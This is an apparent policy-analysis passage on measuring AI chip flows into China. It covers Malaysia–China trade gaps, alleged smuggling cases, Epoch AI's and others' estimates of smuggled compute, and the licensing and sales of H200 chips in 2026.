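If H20 servers caused the gap, it should have shrunk sharply after April 2025, and China's imports from Malaysia should have a unit value closer to $130,000 than to $280,000. To test the Hong Kong explanation more generally, an analyst can add Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong to its exports to China. If the total comes close to $3.8 billion, most of the gap is due to how the shipments were recorded. The trade could still be unlawful, because American export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, and an H100 server needs a licence for either destination.

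The origin rule can also make the gap too small. A server built in Taiwan and diverted through Malaysia still has Taiwanese origin. If the importer declares this truthfully, China will not count the server as an import from Malaysia, and a comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade data will miss it.

Free zones could also explain some of the gap. These are areas, often at ports and airports, where goods can wait or be moved between planes without formally entering the country. National trade statistics often leave such goods out, so an ordinary shipment could be missing from Malaysia's exports but appear in China's imports. Smugglers have used free zones too. Malaysian customs found both of the 2026 batches in the airport's free zone, bound for re-export under false descriptions. The servers were described as computer parts in the June paperwork and as electrical components in the October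 paperwork. If a shipment does enter the statistics, a false description moves it from the server code to another one. An analyst can check for this by repeating the comparison for computers and parts together, which should narrow a gap caused by mislabelling.

Reuters' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* reports that officials linked at least five cases to the same syndicate, with seizures worth more than 100 million ringgit, or roughly $25 million. That is under 1% of the unexplained $3.2 billion, and the batches with published details came after the period Juniewicz covers. The indictment in the table is closer in scale. It alleges a scheme worth over $300 million that used false end-user documents and shipments through Malaysia and Singapore.

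Smuggling probably explains much of the pattern, which fits smugglers' incentives and the methods that prosecutors and customs officers have described. But the $3 billion figure is not a measurement of smuggled chips, because it may include lawful trade through Hong Kong and leave out Taiwanese servers.

### The surge from Taiwan to Malaysia

Hardware has to reach Malaysia before anyone can divert it from there, so analysts also watch Malaysia's imports. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, Tom's Hardware reported, after the researcher Lennart Heim noticed the figure. In March 2023, the total was $3.4 million. It rose to $2.74 billion in April 2025, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The total for the first four months of 2025 was $6.45 billion, compared with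 $4.88 billion for all of 2024.

Many reports called these goods "GPUs", the type of chip Nvidia makes, although the customs category covers computers generally. Reports also disagree on the value for March 2025. TrendForce gives $2.40 billion, while Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* gives $1.96 billion. All three March figures supposedly come from the same Taiwanese trade office, but the reports may include different customs codes or use data from before and after a revision. The highest figure exceeds the lowest by about $530 million, enough to buy some 15,000 AI chips, so anyone using the series should check the original tables and note the codes.

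Trade that grows from $3.4 million to around $2 billion in two years is a real surge on any definition, but what it means is less clear. The Decoder's *US aims to stop Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reports that Malaysia attracted over $25 billion of data-centre investment in 18 months. Microsoft was building three data centres there, and the Chinese company Alibaba opened its third in July 2025. Buyers also had a reason to hurry, because a US rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries, including Malaysia, was due to take effect in May 2025.

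The way to separate local demand from onward shipment is to compare what came in with what is installed:

unaccounted hardware = imports − recorded exports − hardware installed locally − stock awaiting installation

If the $6.45 billion from early 2025 was all eight-chip AI servers at $281,000 to $407,000 each, Malaysia received between 127,000 and 183,000 chips. An installed chip needs around 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so the chips would need 190 to 275 megawatts in total. Buildings that use that much power are hard to hide. If Malaysia's data centres added far less than 190 megawatts of AI capacity over the following year, and its factories did not export the servers openly, much of the hardware probably left the country some other way.

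Installed capacity is the hardest part to estimate. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared AI-related trade with computing capacity worldwide, using the performance of known chip clusters to estimate capacity. If a list of known clusters omits one in Malaysia, its chips will appear to have left the country, so incomplete cluster data exaggerates diversion. Using announced investment instead can understate diversion, because it includes land, buildings and projects that may never open. Servers can also wait months for power, so a comparison over a single quarter is very weak evidence. Monthly trade is volatile too. In the Federal Reserve data, world AI imports fell 17% between January and February 2022.

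Taiwan sent Malaysia $11.3 billion of computers between January 2024 and April 2025. Juniewicz's Malaysian gap of $3.2 billion covers all of 2024 and 2025, yet it equals only 28% of those 16 months of shipments. Unless the true gap is much larger, most of the surge did not go on to China by this route.

Chinese customers may have been behind much of Southeast Asia's AI chip imports. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that the region's imports "basically displaced China". He ranks Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia third, fourth, fifth and eighth in the world for AI chip imports relative to the size of their economies. His reading of who wanted the chips seems reasonable, but it doesn't show where they are now. Malaysia's import figures would be the same whether a Chinese company rented servers in Johor or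 had them smuggled to Shenzhen. A single buyer can also account for much of a country's total. Megaspeed, for example, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS.

### Epoch AI's import explorer

In October 2026, Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, a public database that extends this kind of work worldwide. It combines customs records with domestic production data to estimate each country's share of AI chips. By its estimate, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

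Any estimate of this kind has to deal with re-exports, or it will credit the same chips to several countries. Mexico is a good example. Its imports from Taiwan rose 146% in the year to June 2026, and the United States took 94% of its server exports, according to S&P Global (2026). Suppose Taiwan sends Mexico $200,000 of accelerator boards, and a Mexican factory builds them into a server that it sells to an American buyer for $280,000. Adding up both countries' imports gives $480,000 for a $280,000 server. Subtracting Mexico's exports from its imports gives minus $80,000, as if Mexico had lost hardware. Only a count of the chips, eight in and eight out, gives the right answer of zero. In general:

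chips that stay = imported chips + domestically made chips − exported chips

Huawei's chips enter this sum as domestic production. Estimates of Huawei's output are uncertain, but errors in them have little effect on China's share of the world total. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of the world's compute, so Huawei's output that year would be under 3% of the world total. Even an estimate that was half the true figure would understate China's share of new compute by less than three percentage points.

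The explorer's 10% covers chips located in China, so it leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that these rented chips supply two-fifths of China's AI compute. If the 10% corresponds to the other three-fifths, China can use about 17% of the world's compute. This figure is rough because the two estimates use different methods, but the difference is large enough to make 10% a poor estimate of China's share of usable compute.

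A cumulative share is also slow to reveal a sudden influx. If the compute sold worldwide grows 2.5 times a year, the latest quarter makes up about a fifth of the total sold so far. If China's share of new chips then doubled from 10% to 20% in one quarter, its cumulative share would rise only to 12%, a change well within the likely error. Monthly or quarterly imports would show the change much sooner.

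Customs data is published quickly enough to help detect a sudden influx. TrendForce reported Taiwan's April 2025 exports on 12 May, and the Department of Statistics Malaysia published its *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin December 2025* on 20 January 2026. The analysis took much longer. Juniewicz published the Malaysian finding more than eight months after the period it covers ended.

### When a state withholds or reclassifies its data

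When one country's trade record is missing, analysts can often use its trading partner's record instead. If Malaysia stopped publishing its imports, for example, Taiwan's record of exports to Malaysia would still be available. But this works badly for smuggled goods. If China stopped publishing its server imports by country, analysts would have only Malaysia's record of $0.6 billion in exports, and could not tell that another $3.2 billion was missing.

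Reclassification is easier to catch. If China moved AI servers from the server code to a general machinery code, its recorded server imports would drop suddenly and imports under the other code would rise by a similar amount, while its trading partners' export records stayed the same. Analysts can then compare broader groups of goods, but AI servers become harder to distinguish from everything else in the group. A state can also move a category into a confidential total. Outsiders can see the change, but governments keep trade data confidential for many reasons, so the change alone is weak evidence of an influx.

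Taiwan's customs figures would be the worst to lose, because so many AI servers and boards are first shipped from there. Other countries' records of imports from Taiwan would replace some of the missing data.

Traders can also make the data less useful by mislabeling shipments or not declaring them. Malaysia has required permits for the export and transit of advanced American AI chips since 2025, so an honest declaration is now more likely to lead to an inspection, and more exporters may mislabel their goods. The gap between Malaysian and Chinese figures could then grow even if smuggling did not. China's own restrictions on Nvidia chips tend to narrow the gap, because they give Chinese importers a reason to hide servers too. If both the exporter and the importer mislabel a shipment, or declare nothing, mirror statistics will show no gap.

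Routes will probably change as well. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. McGuire expects smugglers to move to other countries, and mentions Bhutan and Nepal. Shipments through small countries would be easier for outside analysts to detect. An extra $100 million of servers is hard to notice in Malaysia's imports but would stand out in Bhutan's within a month or two, as long as someone was checking Taiwan's exports to every country, not only to the known hubs.

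## Estimating smuggled chips that no record counts

Customs data and Nvidia's accounts miss well-hidden smuggling. Analysts estimate how many chips smugglers have brought into China by starting from the cases that prosecutors and reporters have found and working out how many others there probably are. The most detailed estimate, which Epoch AI published in April 2026, is 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

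Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips at two points: diversion, when a chip leaves the legitimate supply chain outside China, and resale, when someone sells it to a user inside China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both, so in theory the two estimates should match. Epoch AI made each estimate with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation thousands of times with the uncertain inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The spread of the answers shows how uncertain the estimate is.

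### The alleged cases

The diversion count starts with twelve cases from 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI took from indictments and press investigations.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | 39% |
| Aperia and Li Ming | 15,600 | 15,600 | 6% |
| Three brokers in press reports | 9,200 | 9,200 | 3% |
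| Five smaller cases | 3,800 | 3,500 | 1% |
| Total as published | 157,000 | 282,000 | |

The rows don't add up exactly because many of the entries are rough.

The dollar amounts prosecutors announce can be much larger than the value of the chips that arrived. A Houston-area man and his company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). But the authorities seized some of the chips and stopped about $100 million more from leaving, so less than $60 million got through. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that, according to the plea deal, probably reached China. At $60 million, they would have cost about $34,000 each, a plausible price.

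Epoch AI's estimate of about 10,000 chips for Aperia, a Singaporean company, also fits later evidence fairly well. Singapore prosecutors have since said that two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight chips per server, that is about 7,300 chips, and Aperia may have had other customers.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

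Two cases make up nearly 90% of the list, so the diversion estimate depends heavily on how good the evidence for them is.

A company in Southeast Asia paid $2.5 billion for servers in 2024 and 2025 at the direction of the defendants in the Supermicro case, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of servers went to China from late April to mid-May 2025, but they give no figure for the rest of the period. They claim only that "most of the servers" went there overall, in a passage of the indictment quoted by Epoch AI. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the hardware arrived. By its conversion, that is 70,000 to 141,000 H100e, and the $510 million alone is about 29,000.

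The conversion may overstate the number of chips. It implies about $31,000 per chip, which is close to the price of a bare chip, but the company bought complete servers. At the server prices from the customs cases ($281,000 with eight Hopper chips, $407,000 with eight B200s), $2.5 billion buys about 58,000 chips if half are B200s, as Epoch AI assumes. Those chips equal 102,000 H100e, which is 39,000 fewer than the conversion gives. A buyer on this scale may have paid less per server, but that difference is larger than all the cases other than Supermicro and Megaspeed combined.

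There is now little doubt that the scheme existed, since Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and a third defendant is a fugitive (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). The court has moved Liaw's trial to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). A trial might produce a better figure for how many chips arrived.

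Supermicro is not a defendant and denies knowing about the scheme. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained of the company's limited cooperation with the ministry's investigation, and that Supermicro disputes this. Alibaba, which reports named as a recipient, denies receiving the servers.

The Megaspeed evidence is much weaker. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported 136,000 chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit. Epoch AI therefore assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 reached China.

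Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. The ministry replied in November 2026 that it "has never cleared" the company, as CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reports. American officials say they have been investigating since 2024, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*, but they still say only that criminal conduct "may have occurred".

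Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count all its processors, Tom's Hardware reports, and the count may provide better evidence. It should be compared with an up-to-date purchase total, because Megaspeed reportedly kept buying. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* gives a total of $4.8 billion up to February 2026.

### The detection rate

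Leaving out the random draws, the diversion model comes down to one line:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of all diversion detected

If half of the alleged chips arrived and investigators or reporters have detected a quarter of all diversion, the total is 282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 564,000 H100e. Epoch AI's assumptions give a similar arrival share of about 54%, using the midpoints of its ranges for Supermicro and Megaspeed and its 80% allowance for the accuracy of the allegations. The table shows how the total changes with each input.

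| Share that arrived | 10% detected | 25% detected | 80% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 846,000 | 338,000 | 106,000 |
| 50% | 1,410,000 | 564,000 | 176,000 |
| 80% | 2,256,000 | 902,000 | 282,000 |

Lowering the assumed detection rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the total by eight, while raising the assumed share of chips that arrived from 30% to 80% multiplies it by less than three. Epoch AI's full model gives a median diversion estimate of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The middle row of the table varies only the detection rate and covers nearly the same range, so most of the uncertainty comes from that rate, which nobody has measured.

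Epoch AI based its central detection rate of about 25% partly on research on other crimes, citing rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Its main text gives a 90% range of 10 to 80% for chips, but one of its notes gives 10 to 60%. The rationale for using these crimes is that an investigator who catches a repeat offender can find earlier deals in old records, which is much harder with drug smuggling. The Supermicro case is consistent with this, since prosecutors obtained earlier text messages, including one in which Liaw told an executive that he could ship 512 B200s, as Fortune (2026) reports.

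But tax authorities can audit a random sample of returns to find out how much evasion they normally miss, and nobody audits a random sample of exported chips. BIS also has far fewer people to look for offenders. It has six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and its enforcement budget was $55 million in 2024, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. These limits suggest a detection rate below 25%, as does the short time investigators had to find the shipments of late 2025 before Epoch AI published in April 2026.

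The detection rate for chips may also be higher than fraud studies suggest. Those studies usually count offences, but the chip model's input is the share of chips that investigators have detected. If big schemes are easier to notice than small ones, investigators could miss most smugglers and still find most of the chips. The comparison with fraud is a reasonable way to pick a starting value, but it doesn't justify choosing 25% over 15% or 50%.

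Using a fixed detection rate also makes the total jump whenever a large case becomes public. In November 2025, before the Bloomberg article on Megaspeed and the Supermicro indictment, the list would have contained at most 30,000 H100e, and the same formula would have given 60,000 instead of 564,000. Getting 564,000 from that list would have required a detection rate of under 3%. The total can also fall sharply. If Megaspeed's inventory accounts for every chip, it drops from 564,000 to 342,000. A newly exposed scheme was already part of the undetected flow, so an analyst who adds it to the list should usually raise the detection rate as well.

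The share of smuggled chips that prosecutors detect could be estimated from the overlap between two independent searches. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought at least $1 billion of chips into China between April and July 2025. If a third of the servers its reporters found came from schemes that prosecutors also exposed, then prosecutors have probably detected about a third of the flow. Epoch AI says that nobody knows the overlap, but it could be large, because the $510 million of Supermicro servers from that spring would have sold for $765 million to $1.02 billion in China if resale prices were 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. Even a known overlap would tend to overstate the detection rate, because reporters and prosecutors are both more likely to notice large schemes.

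### Counting sellers in China

Because reselling restricted chips is legal in China, many sellers advertise openly and outsiders can count them. This is the basis of the resale estimate:

chips smuggled per year = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that pass through such sellers

In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Grunewald and Fist use a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The low sales figure is typical of the sellers in press reports, and the high one allows for sellers who regularly fill large orders. Epoch AI uses the same ranges for 2024 and assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers of this kind.

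The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips per seller. Multiplying them gives 118,000 chips, and dividing by 0.82 gives 144,000 for the year. But the average seller probably moves more chips than the median seller, because a few sellers are very large. If sales follow the usual long-tailed (lognormal) distribution, the average is about 2,700 chips per seller, and the total before dividing by 0.82 is about 200,000. The volume per seller is much more uncertain than the number of sellers, since the top of its range is 59 times the bottom, compared with four times for the number of sellers.

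For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range to 20 to 200 sellers because there was less reporting. It also allowed for some much larger sellers during the H20 ban, operating at rates of up to 40,000 chips a year, after the Financial Times reported that one seller, Gate of the Era, had moved almost $400 million of chips in about three months.

Adding up sellers' claimed sales can count the same chips twice. If a wholesaler sells 1,000 chips to a smaller dealer who sells them to an AI company, both can truthfully claim sales of 1,000. Some advertisers may also have nothing to sell, but the largest sellers may not advertise at all.

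Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to all the listings gives a total of 98,000 chips in December 2024. This is the same order of magnitude as the other estimates, but it measures stock on one date, not sales over a year. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists, which seems right, since some are probably fake.

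### Combining the two counts

The resale model gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined it with the diversion model by averaging random draws from the two, giving the diversion model more weight because its cases include specific quantities.

Averaging raises the median, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because both models have long upper tails. It also narrows the range, because the two models rarely both produce very low draws at once. The combined range starts at 290,000, higher than the low end of either model. That higher starting point would be justified if the two models' errors were unrelated, but five of the twelve cases are on both lists, and some of the chips reported by the Financial Times may have come from Supermicro.

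A more cautious approach is to treat the two models as competing estimates and draw each sample from one or the other. Assuming that both results are lognormal, a 60:40 average in favour of the diversion model reproduces Epoch AI's published figures almost exactly. Sampling from one model at a time with the same weights gives a median of about 590,000 and a 90% range of roughly 190,000 to 1.9 million. The difference matters most at the low end. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000, but under the same lognormal assumption its diversion model alone gives about a one-in-five chance that the total is lower.

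### Three estimates with shared inputs

Epoch AI compares its results with the CNAS estimate for 2024 and ChinaTalk's for 2025. The table gives medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Year and estimate | Chips, thousands | H100e, thousands |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, CNAS | 136 (17–772) | 103 (13–599) |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169 (66–440) | 159 (64–419) |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216 (123–388) | 312 (176–565) |
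| 2025, Epoch AI | 280 (110–751) | 480 (189–1,289) |

The medians are close relative to their ranges, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because the estimates share many inputs. Epoch AI took its 2024 figures for sellers and volumes from Grunewald and Fist. ChinaTalk used their 2024 total and ran a similar simulation for 2025. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI also both used the Financial Times report and the Supermicro indictment. If the early newspaper counts are wrong about how much a typical seller handles, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. The Malaysian trade gap is more independent, though it covers only one route.

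Epoch AI didn't reuse the part of the CNAS model in which one to ten cloud companies each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert 40 to 99% of them. Grunewald and Fist gave this about a 20% chance of happening in 2024 alongside the smaller sellers. If the Megaspeed allegations are true, they probably gave it too little weight. In October 2023, their median estimate for 2024 was 12,500 smuggled chips, assuming a concerted effort. Their later median for the same year was about eleven times as high.

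News of a single case, Supermicro, raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. Adding 140,000 for 2024 brings its total to 452,000, but that counts every chip smuggled in 2024 as a full H100. Grunewald and Fist assumed that about a third were older A100s, which would lower the total by about 37,000.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 168,000 H100e higher than ChinaTalk's. About a third of the difference comes from the chip mix, since Epoch AI assumes that roughly half the chips were Blackwells. The rest comes from Epoch AI's higher chip count.

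Epoch AI also publishes quarterly estimates, but those for 2024 cannot show a sudden influx within the year, because Epoch divided the annual total in proportion to Nvidia's H100 production one quarter earlier. The estimates rise from about 29,000 H100e in the first quarter to 52,000 in the fourth because Nvidia was making more chips. They would have risen the same way even if smugglers had moved the whole year's total in March.

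## Following licensed sales from approval to delivery

Licensed sales should be the easiest part of an influx to measure, because the exporter has to apply for permission, have the chips tested, invoice the buyer and declare the shipment at the border. The sale of Nvidia's H200 to China in 2026 is the best test so far of whether outsiders can count chips from these records, and the results are mixed. Nvidia's revenue implies that Chinese customers bought roughly 60,000 to 130,000 of its chips by late October 2026. Yet the US government had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD, and Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong.

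### What the January 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X, both qualify. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so its total processing performance is about 16,000. A chip just under the processing limit would count as about 1.3 H100e.

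BIS now considers applications for these chips case by case if the exporter makes certain certifications. The exporter must tell BIS how many units of the chip it has shipped to customers in the United States, and its exports to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of that number. BIS's introduction to the rule states the cap in units and the regulation itself uses total processing performance, but the two are equivalent for a single chip model. The count runs from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the application, so the allowance grows as American customers buy more. If American customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could export up to 500,000.

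An independent American laboratory must also test every shipment in the United States before export, though it may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. It checks that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims, so its certificate is better evidence of which chips a shipment contains than of how many.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. By default, BIS still refuses licences for shipments from other countries, transfers between companies inside China and exports to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. An H200 that reached China directly from Taiwan or Malaysia is therefore very unlikely to have had a licence. But the presence of an H200 in a Chinese data centre, which was good evidence of smuggling before 2026, is no longer enough by itself.

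The 25% charge is collected as an import duty, separately from the BIS rule. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the government would take a 25% fee on these sales (JD Supra, 2026), and on 14 January he imposed a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States before exporting them to China, so they incur the duty on the way in. Business Today treats the 25% as a condition of the BIS rule, but the rule doesn't mention it. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* gives the government's share as 15%, which comes from an earlier deal on the H20.

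### Trade records from the American stopover

Sending the chips through the United States should make them easier to track. A licensed H200 should appear in American statistics as an import from Taiwan and then as an export to China or Hong Kong. American export statistics also separate foreign-made goods from domestic ones, and a Taiwanese chip still counts as foreign-made after a laboratory test. An analyst would therefore look for a sudden rise in exports of foreign-made computer parts from the United States to China or Hong Kong.

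The rise should be large enough to see, since Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October 2026, or an average of $800 million a month. Duty receipts could provide another check. The duty on $2.4 billion of chips would be $600 million, or less if Nvidia declared a lower value at import than it charged its customers. This check would be less useful if the receipts also included duty on many other chips.

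Comparing the American figures with China's would be harder because China would normally record a licensed H200 as Taiwanese, by its country of origin. An analyst who compared American exports to China with Chinese imports from the United States would find a large gap and might mistake it for false declarations. Hong Kong also reports its trade separately from the mainland, which complicates the comparison further.

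No outside group seems to have published these comparisons for the H200 yet. They would be worth making because they don't depend on what Nvidia discloses about China.

### Nvidia's sales, quarter by quarter

Deliveries began long after the first approvals. By May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200, but none had received any, according to Reuters reporting in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nvidia's accounts also show no shipments of Hopper data-centre chips to China in the quarter to 26 April. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

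Beijing was also beginning to allow some purchases. The Information reported in July that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which carries a Reuters report. Officials wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

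In the quarter to 26 July, H200 sales to China were less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue, or under $890 million. In the following quarter, licensed Hopper sales reached $2.4 billion, about 2.2% of data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that figure on a 17 November call and said that Nvidia was no longer shipping the chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

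Nvidia doesn't publish the price of a licensed H200. Epoch AI's range for an H100 or H200 in 2024 is $25,000 to $32,000. At those prices, $2.4 billion would buy 75,000 to 96,000 chips, or about 86,000 at $28,000 each. Nvidia may have charged Chinese buyers more to recover the duty. If it added 25% to the highest price, $2.4 billion would buy 60,000. The upper estimate is 132,000 chips since sales resumed, which includes the full $890 million from the previous quarter and assumes the lowest price.

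Kress's figure covers all licensed Hopper products, and Financial Express rightly warns against treating it as revenue from the H200 alone. If a quarter of the money came from H20s at $12,000 each, China would have bought 50,000 H20s and about 64,000 H200s, together equal to 72,000 H100e. The total would be 86,000 H100e if all the chips were H200s. Uncertainty about the mix of chips therefore matters less than uncertainty about the price.

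By either calculation, the October quarter was substantial. Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to April 2025, before the licence requirement stopped them, were worth almost twice as much but supplied only about 60,000 H100e. But Epoch AI estimates that smuggling brought in an average of 120,000 H100e a quarter in 2025, so even the best quarter of licensed H200 sales probably gave China less new compute than smuggling had. That quarter added only about 3% to the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates China can use.

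### The committee's licence records

On 19 November Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish normally confidential licence data. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) gives the approved total as 879,868 chips in 21 applications as of 11 May.

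If all of those chips had arrived, they would have added at least 880,000 H100e, almost a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's stock. But the records label the entries "Approved, not shipped", as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes. The records stop in May, when none of the buyers had received any chips, so the label doesn't conflict with Nvidia's later sales or show that the chips were still unshipped in November.

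The approvals include many AMD chips, so they can't be compared directly with Nvidia's revenue. The supplier breakdown below comes from Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026), and the totals for Baidu and the carmaker BYD come from The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
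|---|---|---|
| Tencent and a subsidiary | 75,000 | about 75,000 |
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | about 75,000 | about 75,000 |
| DiDi | 24,780 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none reported |
| Baidu | 43,000, supplier not reported | |
| BYD | 4,000, supplier not reported | |

At least 225,000 of the approved chips are AMD's, which leaves at most about 655,000 for Nvidia. Any MI325X chips that AMD delivered would be in addition to those in Nvidia's accounts.

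The number 75,000 appears so often that it looks like a limit on what each buyer could get from each supplier. The 3.4 million chips that companies requested are an even poorer guide to deliveries. Alibaba alone requested about 950,000, according to Business Today, and was allowed 75,000. Some buyers had applications with both Nvidia and AMD and may not have wanted all the chips they requested.

A similar disclosure in 2021 offers one way to guess how many approved chips an exporter will ship. Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* reports that Congress published records of 301 licences, worth almost $103 billion in total, for suppliers to Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The Commerce Department replied that exporters use only about half of all licences, according to Up News Info's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for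 U.S. goods*. Applying that share to the 2026 approvals would give 440,000 chips, more than three times the highest number that Nvidia's revenue supports. AMD's deliveries might account for some of the difference. But the share of licences used may not match the share of goods shipped, and the department's figure covers many products that Beijing had no reason to keep out.

The 2021 licences were generally valid for four years. If the H200 licences last nearly as long, Nvidia could resume shipments without new approvals, unless BIS revoked the old ones. The approvals therefore help to show how large a future influx could be, even though they are a bad measure of what has arrived.

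The records also cast doubt on where some of the chips would have gone. Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast calls smuggling fronts. According to Freedom Bunker, New York Times reporters found empty offices at both addresses and ownership links to companies under American sanctions. It is unclear whether BIS approved sales through either company. If it did, an analyst with a correct count of the licensed chips could still misidentify who had them.

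### The chips in Hong Kong

Most of the published figures are compatible with Nvidia's revenue. The report of a stockpile in Hong Kong is the exception.

| Measure | Chips | Compatible with Nvidia's revenue? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by BIS by 11 May 2026, Nvidia and AMD | 879,868 | yes, as an upper limit |
| Reported limit on Beijing's approvals | under 200,000 | yes |
| Sold by Nvidia up to 25 October 2026 | 60,000 to 132,000 | |
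| Received, if three to ten companies got 10,000 each | 30,000 to 100,000 | yes |
| Reported in storage in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | no |

The estimate of chips received comes from one of Reuters' sources, who said that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. If "several" means three to five, they had between 30,000 and 50,000 chips. If all ten companies with American approval had obtained that many each, the total would be 100,000. Nvidia's revenue would be enough to account for either total, and any additional chips sold could have been in transit or in Hong Kong.

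Nvidia's licensed sales to China came to less than $3.3 billion by 25 October, too little to account for another 600,000 chips, which would sell for $16.8 billion at $28,000 each. Even if all that revenue came from the chips in Hong Kong, their average price would be under $5,500, less than half the price of the much weaker H20.

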